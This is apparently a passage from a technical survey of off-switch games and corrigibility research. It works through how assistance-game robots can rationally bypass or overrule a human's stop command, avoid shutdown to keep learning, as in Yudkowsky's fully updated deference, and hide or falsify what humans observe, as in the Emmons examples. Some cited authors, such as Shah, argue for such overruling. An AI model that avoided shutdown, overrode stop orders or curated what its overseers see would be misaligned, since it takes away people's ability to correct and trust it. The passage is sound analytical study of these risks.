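The printed paper swaps these two cases. As printed, Δ could never be negative, and waiting would look valuable to a robot with nothing to learn. In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick derives the correct expression for a robot that would otherwise act.

Both expressions are at most 0. They equal 0 only if the human is certain to make the right choice, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. This is Corollary 1 of the paper: for a robot that is certain of the reward, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. Even then, waiting merely ties with the robot's best alternative. If the garage robot is certain that the boxes are clutter, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, then

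Δ = -10 × 0.05 = -0.5,

and it does better to bypass her. It would make the same calculation if its certainty were unjustified and she in fact treasured the boxes. An uncertain robot can tolerate some human error, and the paper's Theorem 2 works out how much for normally distributed beliefs.

### How far the theorem meets the four requirements

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that in some toy problems CIRL satisfies all the criteria set by Soares and colleagues. This is generous to the off-switch game, which leaves out several things a corrigible machine is supposed to do or avoid.

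The model does cover a robot that prevents the human from pressing the switch. Acting at once represents every way of getting round the switch, and Theorem 1 shows that the robot gains nothing by it when the human is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. If the human is perfectly rational, this can't be better than waiting, since waiting already yields max(U, 0), the most that any choice between acting and switching off could yield. But it could be just as good, and it could be better if she sometimes made mistakes.

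By Theorem 1, the robot also has no reason to press its own switch, because waiting is always worth at least as much as being off. The game has no move for provoking the human into a press, but the same reasoning extends to that case, because manipulating her in either direction makes her decision useless as a guide to U. The garage robot receives 0 instead of 9 if it frightens her into pressing the switch whatever she thinks of the boxes, and 4 if it talks her out of ever pressing it.

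This holds only if the robot can't change U. Neth observes that the robot's proposal might alter the human's preferences, and that the robot might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. If the robot could persuade the human to stop treasuring the boxes, and counted her new preferences as the ones to satisfy, throwing the boxes out would be worth 10 for certain. The standard game excludes this by keeping θ fixed.

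The game's rules guarantee that the robot obeys a shutdown command, because the game ends with a payoff of 0 once the human presses the switch. Carey and Everitt's model adds a later decision in which the agent can ignore the command. A garage robot that believed the human was rational would obey even if it had this choice, because her pressing the switch would convince it that she treasured the boxes and that acting was worth -50. But it would obey because it had come to agree with her, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down even if it still thinks carrying on would be better.

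Setting the payoff of switching off to 0 also assumes that switching off is harmless. Soares and colleagues mention an agent partway through constructing a building, which might endanger people nearby if it abandoned its heavy machinery. Carey and Everitt make harmless shutdown a separate condition, which they call caution. Without it, an agent that obeys every command could still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that a sensible human would never switch it off.

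The logic of the off-switch game gives some reason for optimism about successors, although the game itself contains none. Suppose the garage robot builds a helper to clear the shelf. A helper that ignores the switch is worth 4, and one that waits for the human is worth 9, so the robot would give up as much as 5 in value to include a working switch. The indifferent agent would give up nothing. But the robot's reason to include the switch lasts only as long as its uncertainty. Once the human has told it that the boxes are clutter, both helpers are worth 10, and the robot has no reason to give up anything for the switch.

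## Deference when humans err and robots grow certain

The proof that the garage robot waits for the human assumes that she stops every harmful action and never stops a good one. Real people misread proposals, lose their tempers and press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler would probably not understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly, so the car should not give the toddler a way to turn it off. This argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

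### A noisily rational human

To study such cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(-U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. (In many other papers, a large β means a more rational human.) If β = 1, she wrongly stops an action worth +2 about 12% of the time, but an action worth +5 less than 1% of the time.

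Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, when its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] - |μ|Pr(C).

In the first term, σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, which measures how unsure the robot is. The slope of π, π′(U), measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow the action when its value rises slightly. The average of this slope over the robot's belief is a rough measure of the human's rationality. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the human's choice depends strongly on the action's value.

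In the second term, C is the event that she corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means pressing the switch. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so a correction means letting it go ahead. The robot would expect to lose |μ|Pr(C) if these corrections occurred at random.

The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed U, which holds for any smooth function f:

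E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

If f is π, the left side is the value of waiting. When μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, and subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′(U)] - μ(1 - E[π(U)]), where 1 - E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. When μ is negative, the alternative is switching off, which is worth 0, and E[π(U)] is already the probability of a correction. (The paper's proof sketch swaps these two cases, but the theorem is right.)

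For a robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, the two terms change with β as follows:

| β | σ²E[π′(U)] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Either |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.44 | -0.21 | Act at once |

The tie at β = 2 is exact. For a noisily rational human, Δ is positive precisely when

β < σ² / (2|μ|).

To see why, suppose that the robot knows the size of U but not its sign, so the action is worth either +u or -u. The odds that the robot's best guess is right are e^(2|μ|u/σ²) to 1, and the odds that the human chooses correctly are e^(u/β) to 1. If β is below the limit, her odds are better whatever the size of u, so the robot should leave the decision to her, but if β is above it, the robot is the better judge.

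The limit falls quickly as the robot learns. Reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 lowers it from 2 to 0.125. The car with the toddler has a small σ and a passenger with a large β, so it does better by driving on.

### How many mistakes a robot can tolerate

Theorem 2 does not cover the garage robot, because the robot thinks that U is either +10 or -50, which is not a bell-shaped belief. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) argue that normal beliefs and noisily rational humans are often unnatural assumptions, and they allow the robot to have any belief. They replace the erring human with a rational player whose goal is random. With some probability she maximises the human's utility, and otherwise she minimises it. This can represent human error because she has only two options, so any mistake means choosing the worse one.

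Their formula for the value of waiting leads to a simple limit on how often the human can err. Suppose that an action causes a loss L with probability p and otherwise brings a gain G. Suppose also that the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε in either case. Acting at once is worth

(1 - p)G - pL.

If the robot waits, it receives the gain only when she correctly allows the action, and suffers the loss only when she wrongly allows it:

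(1 - p)(1 - ε)G - pεL.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

pL - ε[(1 - p)G + pL],

which is positive if ε is below

ε* = pL / ((1 - p)G + pL).

In the garage, p = 0.1, L = 50 and G = 10, so ε* = 5 / (9 + 5) = 0.357. The robot should wait even for a human who makes the wrong choice a third of the time. (This is the limit when acting beats switching off. When switching off is the better alternative, the limit is 1 - ε*. Neither limit exceeds one half, so a human who chooses at random is never worth waiting for.)

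Now suppose the robot learns more about her and becomes more confident that the boxes are clutter. The table shows what happens if she errs 5% of the time.

| Probability that she treasures the boxes | Act at once | Wait for her | Highest error rate worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 8.30 | 35.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.00 | 8.90 | 20.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.80 | 9.26 | 9.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.40 | 9.38 | 4.8% |
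| 0.001 | 9.94 | 9.49 | 0.5% |

When p reaches 0.01, the robot overrules her, although she is as reliable as before. If she says "stop", the robot still raises its probability that she treasures the boxes from 0.01 to 0.16. But it would need a probability above 1/6 to prefer leaving them alone, so it throws them out anyway. Since no answer she could give would change what it does, it has no reason to wait for one.

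Wängberg and colleagues let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. At p = 0.01, almost every action the robot proposes is good, so it loses most from unnecessary vetoes. A human who stops 1% of good actions is worth waiting for even if she fails to stop 80% of bad ones, but one who stops 6% of good actions is not, even if she stops every bad one. A confident robot would therefore bypass an anxious supervisor who presses the switch whenever she is in doubt.

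Their formula multiplies her average error rate by the average gain or loss, which is correct only if her errors are unrelated to the size of the stakes. Suppose that a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and that she wrongly stops half of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 19. She errs 25% of the time, so the formula gives waiting a value of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 when the action is good. The true value is 9.75. The formula therefore undervalues waiting for people who take more care when more is at stake. The garage example avoids this problem because it has only one possible gain and one possible loss.

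A robot also defers for longer when the possible losses are large. If throwing out the boxes could leave the human 1,000,000 worse off instead of 50, the robot would wait for her, despite her 5% error rate, until p fell below about one in two million. A capable robot might become that confident, but it would need far more evidence than a robot that could do only modest harm.

With several robots, more human error doesn't always mean less deference. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two robots that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. They calculate the robots' equilibrium strategies, in which neither robot can do better by changing strategy alone. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, a less rational human sometimes makes one of them more likely to ask. The paper calls such behaviour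 "counterintuitive" and offers no simple rule for predicting it. These conflicts can't arise in an assistance game, where all players have the same reward, but two robots from different manufacturers might well have them.

### Obedience against performance

The off-switch paper takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but a real robot would have to learn what a person wants largely from her commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who orders one of several actions at each step, and a robot that decides whether to carry out the order. The reward of each action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The robot estimates them from her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

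This robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what the human says. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that follows every order. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can help her more than the fully obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying.

The optimal robot acts on the average of the human's weights under its posterior belief. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, it never does worse than a blindly obedient robot, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, its obedience falls to the rate at which her orders are optimal. If one order in twenty is a mistake, a robot that has learned her weights perfectly disobeys one in twenty. When the human is less rational, the robot has more to gain in the long run, but it takes longer to achieve that gain because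 her orders are noisier evidence.

A robot's initial obedience depends on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and chooses the weights that make the human's orders most probable. It obeys her first order if any weights would make that order the best action, provided its designer allows large enough weights. No other robot that estimates the weights is more obedient to a first order. The optimal robot may refuse a first order because its prior can outweigh a single order.

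The maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same if its designer gets β wrong, because changing β rescales the estimated weights without changing which action looks best. The optimal robot doesn't have this protection, so Milli and colleagues suggest that the "optimal" policy may be the worse choice for a designer who is unsure of the model.

They tested a different kind of error in simulations with ten actions, ten features and β = 2. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was too obedient, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. A robot whose model lacked features the human cared about was not obedient enough, and it sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. This is probably because fewer orders make sense under a model with fewer features, so the robot treats more of them as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that a robot with such an incomplete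 model will keep making wrong choices indefinitely.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features that lets the robot reject its whole model, which Bayes' rule alone does not. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had it seen only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always pass, so a robot that often fails concludes that its model is wrong and remains obedient. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

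These humans were simulated, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not truly noisily rational. The model also treats an order to shut down like any other, so a robot that disobeys one order in twenty would apply the same reasoning to "switch off" as to "put that box on the left". Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

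### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI, argues that the prospect of learning can undermine deference before the learning has happened. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which has five main steps:

1. An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because it thinks they know something about the goal that it does not.
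2. People's behaviour reflects what they know, so the AI can learn it by observing them without letting them shut it down.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it expects to pursue the goal better than people would, and so has no further reason to defer.
4. A capable AI can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid shutdown.
5. Nobody knows how to write a prior that would reliably lead the AI to the right goal, so people still need to be able to stop it.

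In Arbital's example, an AI thinks three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, are equally likely to be correct. No outcome is good under all three. The AI starts to optimise for U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

The AI could now aim for a compromise c between the two, or shut down and let people pursue what they want. If people would achieve v₂ when U₂ is correct and v₃ when U₃ is correct, the AI prefers shutting down to the compromise when

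½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Suppose the compromise scores 50 out of 100 under either function, and people would score 70 under the correct one. The AI then shuts down, even though it may be much better than people at achieving a known goal. So far, this is the same reasoning that makes the garage robot wait.

Yudkowsky then adds another option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, learns whether U₂ or U₃ is correct, and optimises for that one. If it expects to score 95 this way, it no longer prefers shutdown, which scores 70. The earlier comparison favoured people only because it left out this option.

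Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede much of the second step when they admit that a robot might bypass its switch if it could learn from another source. In the garage, with p = 0.1, the value of giving the decision to someone who errs with probability e is

9(1 - e) - 5e = 9 - 14e.

Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time is therefore worth 8.30. Inferring what the boxes mean to her from the letters inside is worth 8.86 if this misleads the robot only 1% of the time. The robot could also read the letters without touching the switch. But if they suggest that the boxes are clutter, p falls to about 0.001, and the robot will overrule anyone who errs more than about 0.6% of the time.

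A designer might try to block the second step by making the AI believe that it cannot learn the goal from observation, but Arbital argues that this also removes its reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people's actions to depend on which utility function is correct, so it can learn from watching them. If people would act the same way in every case and still do well, the AI could probably find a single course of action that does even better. And if the AI's uncertainty has nothing to do with people's behaviour, it has no reason to consult them and will maximise the average over the possibilities.

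The third step is weaker than it looks because Arbital compares the AI with people working alone, whereas people who switch off an AI will often repair it and switch it on again, or build a better one. An AI that took this into account would value shutdown more highly. It might still prefer to stay on if it expected the repaired version to be no better than itself, or if it thought the people repairing it would make mistakes.

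The fourth step relies on the principle that a Bayesian cannot expect its belief to shift in a predictable direction, because it would already have shifted. If people can predict that the AI will eventually want to run things without them, so can a sufficiently capable AI. However, it can foresee that it will become certain without knowing what it will become certain of. The garage robot may know that it will soon understand what the boxes mean to her, but this gives it no reason to throw them out now. It does have a reason to stay switched on, because it expects to use the answer later.

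Arbital accepts that people could let an AI improve itself at any speed if it were sure to arrive at the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger that it won't, with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and may try to learn it, but it is certain about the paperclips. If its prior gives every other goal a probability of zero, humans can correct its view of the colour, but no amount of learning will make it give up the paperclips.

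### Many rounds, mistakes and the cost of asking

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* reaches a similar conclusion by changing the rules of the off-switch game one at a time. In its version, the human can tell the robot to shut down, but the robot chooses whether to comply.

The first change is to let the game last for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth -1 and the other +1. The robot knows neither value and proposes the bad action first. The human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would lose nothing by obeying, but here it has 99 rounds left in which it might find something useful to do. So instead of shutting down, it skips a round and proposes the other action.

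The post fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting down the robot. A rational human then says "shut down" only when the robot has nothing worthwhile to offer, so in that case the robot has no reason to stay on. This works in the example, but it requires the human to know what else the robot could do.

A fallible human might, for instance, tell the robot to shut down after 10% of good proposals. If the robot knows this, it may ignore her. Her error rate is also likely to rise with the length of the plan she judges, and a robot that works over many rounds will make long plans. One suggested remedy is to ask her only about small steps that she can easily evaluate.

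But asking takes up people's attention. A household robot that asked for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion would be nearly useless. When questions burden people, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The remedy for human error therefore works only if asking demands little attention, which is unlikely when the robot has to ask about every small step.

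The paper takes a fairly optimistic view of failures of corrigibility. In most of its examples, the robot pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. The paper suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying when it is safe to fall slightly short of it. That view fits the game with many rounds, where the robot merely declines to shut down, but not the garage robot at p = 0.01, which throws out the boxes after being told to stop.

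### When an assistant should overrule a mistake

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who have developed assistance games, does not think it is a flaw that a well-informed assistant sometimes refuses to let people switch it off. If a toddler has a tantrum and wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves, because that would be terrible for the toddler. Similarly, an assistant that really knows what someone wants should not let them ruin it by accident.

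Shah also thinks an assistant would learn a great deal before it stopped asking. An AI with billions of years ahead of it would gain by spending a thousand of them to learn one bit about human values, if that bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything the AI did afterwards. He thinks people distrust an AI with a fixed objective because they expect the objective to be wrong, and that an assistant that had learned this much should get it right. He accepts that this depends on a correct set of possible rewards and a correct model of how people behave, and that there is less room for error if people cannot switch the assistant off.

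The garage example shows when his reply holds. If p really is 0.01, a robot that overrules a human who errs 5% of the time gains 0.02 per shelf. If the robot is overconfident and p is really 0.1, it loses 4.30 per shelf. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 1 in 200 chance that the robot is overconfident in this way should therefore prefer one that always waits. The robot cannot make this comparison itself, because p already includes any doubt it has about its own figures.

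If the human errs 30% of the time, overruling her raises the payoff by 2.62 per shelf when the robot is right and lowers it by only 0.80 when the robot is overconfident. The designer should then let the robot decide unless the chance of overconfidence is above 77%. Shah's reply is convincing for toddlers and others who are much less reliable than the machine. It is least convincing for a competent adult whose judgement is almost as good as the robot's, because overruling her would help very little and could do a lot of harm.

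Designers could respond by keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. The loss is smallest when the human is reliable. In the garage, holding p at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.01 lowers the payoff by 0.02 per shelf if she errs 5% of the time and by 2.62 if she errs 30% of the time, not counting the loss from interruptions.

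It also matters which evidence the designer tells the robot to discount. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 and watches how the human treats similar boxes, and each observation that she sees them as clutter should multiply its odds by 19. A single observation then makes it overrule a human who errs 5% of the time. If the robot instead treats each observation as only doubling the odds, it overrules her after four. Discounting the evidence delays the loss of deference but doesn't prevent it.

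If the designer discounts the human's final decision in the same way, the plan backfires. If her decision only doubles the odds, the robot is treating her as someone who errs a third of the time, and it would overrule her after a single observation, even a discounted one. To preserve deference for longer, the designer has to make the robot doubt what it infers from her behaviour while still trusting her when she tells it to stop.

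## Deference when the robot knows things the human does not

Trusting the human's final "stop" makes sense only if she knows what she is stopping. In the original off-switch game she always does, which is part of why the robot waits for her. Suppose instead that the garage robot has opened the boxes and she hasn't. They contain her father's letters with probability 0.2 and old magazines with probability 0.8. She knows whether she would treasure the letters, but the robot doesn't and assigns this a probability of 0.5. Throwing out the boxes is worth -50 if they contain letters she would treasure, and +10 otherwise. The chance of losing 50 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as before.

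The robot can't tell her what it found. If it waits for her answer no matter what is in the boxes, she learns nothing about them from its proposal. A human who would treasure the letters expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-50) = -2 from saying yes, so she says no. A human who wouldn't treasure them says yes. The average payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Now suppose the robot throws out magazines without asking and waits only when it finds letters. She can work out what a question means, so she stops the robot if she treasures letters and lets it go ahead if she doesn't. The average payoff is

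0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 9.

The human makes no mistakes and the robot has her payoff, yet the robot does best to bypass her four times out of five.

### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber and colleagues study such situations in general by adding private information to the off-switch game. The game starts with a random state of the world, which includes the human's preferences and facts such as what is in the boxes. The human and the robot each receive a private observation that depends on the state. The game then proceeds as before, and both receive the same payoff, which has one value if the action goes ahead and another (0 in all the examples here) if it doesn't.

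Both players know the rules, the probabilities and the payoffs, but neither sees the other's observation. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and the game lasts one round. In the basic version, the players can't talk. In an extended version, each sends the other one message from a fixed list after seeing its own observation but before the robot moves. Sending a message doesn't reduce the payoff either, and a longer list lets a player say more.

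Optimal play means a pair of policies with the highest average payoff of any pair. As with the red and blue stickers, this assumes the two players have somehow settled on the same pair.

### Deleting files

In the paper's main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

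| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, whereas legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 - 5)/2 = -1, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth (-1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The average payoff is 1.

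The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and waiting for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code is worth (3 - 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average, because the human stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no pair of policies does better.

This policy sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1. She would have prevented this if she had known about it, but an assistant that always waited would not have prevented it, because she approves everything on version 2.0. Waiting would only let her block legacy code on version 1.0, where the code works.

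A more general form of the original result holds. If the human's observation already reveals everything the robot's does about the state, then in some optimal pair the robot always waits. The human needn't know everything about the state, or even exactly what the robot saw. Conversely, if the human's observation adds nothing to the robot's, then in some optimal pair the robot never waits. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, the robot can wait less often when the human learns more or when the robot learns less, contrary to what one might expect.

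### Better-informed humans and worse-informed robots

Giving either player extra information never lowers the average payoff of optimal play, but it does change which policies are best. Any pair of policies lets the action go ahead in some situations and prevents it in others. With new information, the players can distinguish situations they previously had to treat alike, and the best way to do this may involve less waiting.

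In a variant of the file example, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
| 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She then says no to both kinds of version 1 and yes to version 2.0. The assistant waits for her answer with both types of code, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

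If the human can now see the full version number, she can say yes to version 1.1 and still say no to version 1.0. Both answers are right for type B and wrong for type A. If the assistant waited with type A, she would block a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1, so it runs type A at once and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant still always waited. The assistant defers to her less even though she knows more, because judging type B better makes her judge type A worse.

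A robot that knows less can also defer less. In Garber and colleagues' example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and sometimes adds new ones by accident. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. Again, all six combinations are equally likely:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
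| Expert | -4 | -1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart fixes many bugs without asking and otherwise waits. When it waits, novices say yes and experts say no, so the assistant makes every worthwhile repair and no harmful ones. The average payoff is 11/6, or about 1.83.

Suppose the assistant can't distinguish "some" bugs from "many", so it must treat them the same way. If it waits, an expert who can't see the number of bugs says no, and loses a repair worth 2 when there are many. If it acts, she gets that repair but loses 1 when there are only some. Acting is better on balance, so this less perceptive assistant waits only when there are few bugs. This removes a veto that the expert was using well, and the average payoff falls to about 1.67.

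### Messages between human and robot

A robot that can explain itself can wait more often, because the human can then make a better decision. With full communication, where the robot has a separate message for everything it might observe, some optimal policy pair has it always wait. In the file example, the assistant can announce the type of code and let the human decide, for an average payoff of 2.

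A short list of messages can instead make the robot defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, the robot can be in one of three situations, two of them rare with high stakes and one common with low stakes. If the robot can't send messages, it always waits, and the human allows the action only when her own observation shows that it is good in all three situations. If the robot has two messages, it uses them to tell her which of the rare situations it is in. It has no message left for the common situation, and reusing one would make that message ambiguous, so it acts without waiting. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the robot now waits only 2% of the time. With a third message, it is again optimal for the robot to always wait.

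(As printed, the example contains a tie. With two messages, the robot could do just as well by always waiting and using one message for two situations. Raising the smallest gain in the example by half removes the tie, so the general claim holds.)

Removing the human's ability to send messages can also make the robot wait less. In the paper's example, when she can first send one of two messages, the robot waits 40% of the time, acts at once 20% of the time and switches itself off 40% of the time. Without her message, it waits 20% of the time and switches itself off the other 80%. By the paper's definition, the robot now defers less, but it also no longer acts without asking. It switches itself off more often because it lacks the information to do anything useful in most situations. A designer worried about robots that evade shutdown should not count this as the same kind of failure as acting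 without asking.

Full communication from the human to the robot has the opposite effect of full communication from the robot to the human. If she can tell it everything she has observed, including her preferences, some optimal pair has the robot never wait. If both can tell each other everything, there are optimal pairs of both kinds, and the choice between them depends on something outside the model. For example, the small inconvenience of interrupting her would favour not asking.

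Even the garage robot's incentive to wait is fragile in this way. If the robot can say what is in the boxes, full deference (always waiting) becomes one of the best options, with a value of 9, but asking only about letters is worth the same.

### A human who ignores what a question reveals

In the garage example, the human could infer from the robot's question that it had found letters. Real people may not reason this far, so Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides from her own observation alone and ignores what the robot's decision to ask might reveal. She gives the same answers as before in the garage, version-number and bug-fixing examples, so the robot's reason to bypass her doesn't depend on the two of them using its questions as a coded signal.

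But with such a human, extra information can lower the payoff. One example has three equally likely situations. The action is worth +1 in the first, either +2 or -3 with equal probability in the second, and -4 in the third. Only the robot knows which value applies in the second. If the human can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the first, because in the second it is worth -0.5 on average. The average payoff is then 1/3.

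If she can't tell the first situation from the second, she allows the action in both, because they are worth +0.25 on average. The robot waits when it sees that the second situation would be worth +2, and switches itself off when it sees that the value would be -3. The average payoff rises to 1/2, so a robot that could choose what to show her would have a reason to show her less.

### Why a helpful robot might hide information

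*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines when a robot that shares the human's payoff would limit what she sees. It defines an action as interfering with her observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave her better informed.

A shared payoff often favours openness. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine with logging switched off, and the installation fails half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and -2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth -0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant shares her payoff, so it switches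 on the log even though this reveals its own failures. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues showed that RLHF, by contrast, can give an assistant a reason to hide error messages.

Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for interference. The most innocent is that the robot may have no other way to pass on what it knows. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Some won't work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If it can edit the list but can't comment on it, it does best to hide the incompatible versions. If only one of four versions works, hiding the other three raises her chance of picking it from 1/4 to 1, even if she doesn't know the assistant changed the list.

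This is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision maker, once one looks at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single act of hiding. Someone who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, but couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere.

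They also give two conditions under which some optimal pair avoids even individual acts of interference. One is that the robot has no private information, and the other is that it has a free and unlimited channel to the human. They don't expect the second condition to solve the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In one example, a human is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. Both are designed for ordinary processing, and she only weakly prefers one. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and she has a strong preference about that. If she picks the machine she likes best now, her choice reveals nothing useful about that stronger preference. So the assistant makes one of the two machines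 look as if it had graphics processors, and sees which she picks.

This incentive remains even if the assistant can send her messages, because the assistant lacks information that only she has. It disappears if both can communicate freely, or if she uses her choice as a signal, for instance by picking the first machine to indicate that she prefers graphics processors. Emmons and colleagues consider such signalling implausible, since the two would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore her preference between the machines on offer.

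The remaining reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better than the other, by 1 or by 7 with equal probability. A long manual page tells the human which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so its advantage is 4 on average. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, the results are as follows:

| What she reads | Advantage she sees | Chance of error | Average payoff |
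|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Manual | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |

The manual is worth 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary. When she learns from it that little is at stake, she becomes careless, and she loses more from this than she gains from taking extra care when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but their calculation ignores length and relies entirely on the noisily rational model. A perfectly rational human would do equally well with either page.

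Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers, one of which only she can see. The robot sees the other number for some of the products, and can hide products from her. When the robot had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. With more private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, though hiding too many wasted her information. When she chose almost at random, the robot did best to hide four products and so make the choice for her, even though it had seen its number for only two products and she had seen hers for all five.

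### What the human might still object to

By definition, optimal play gives the human the highest average payoff that she and the robot can achieve with the information they have. So within the model, she loses nothing on average when the robot bypasses her or hides things from her. Ordering the robot to always wait would lower her average payoff from 9 to 5 in the garage example and from 1.75 to 1 in the file example.

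Garber and colleagues point out, however, that the payoff in the model may not represent everything she cares about. In the game, for example, an action is worth the same with or without her permission. Suppose she minds being bypassed, and each time makes the outcome worth c less to her. The selective garage robot bypasses her 80% of the time, so its policy is worth 9 - 0.8c to her. If c is greater than 5, she would be better off with a robot that always waits. The robot would then wait if its payoff included this loss, but not if it counted only the boxes.

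She also has to trust the robot, because once the boxes are gone she can't check that they held magazines. A robot that had misjudged the contents, or that had a different payoff from hers, might leave the same empty shelf. The model rules this out by making the payoffs and the rules common knowledge, but a real owner would need some other reason to trust the robot.

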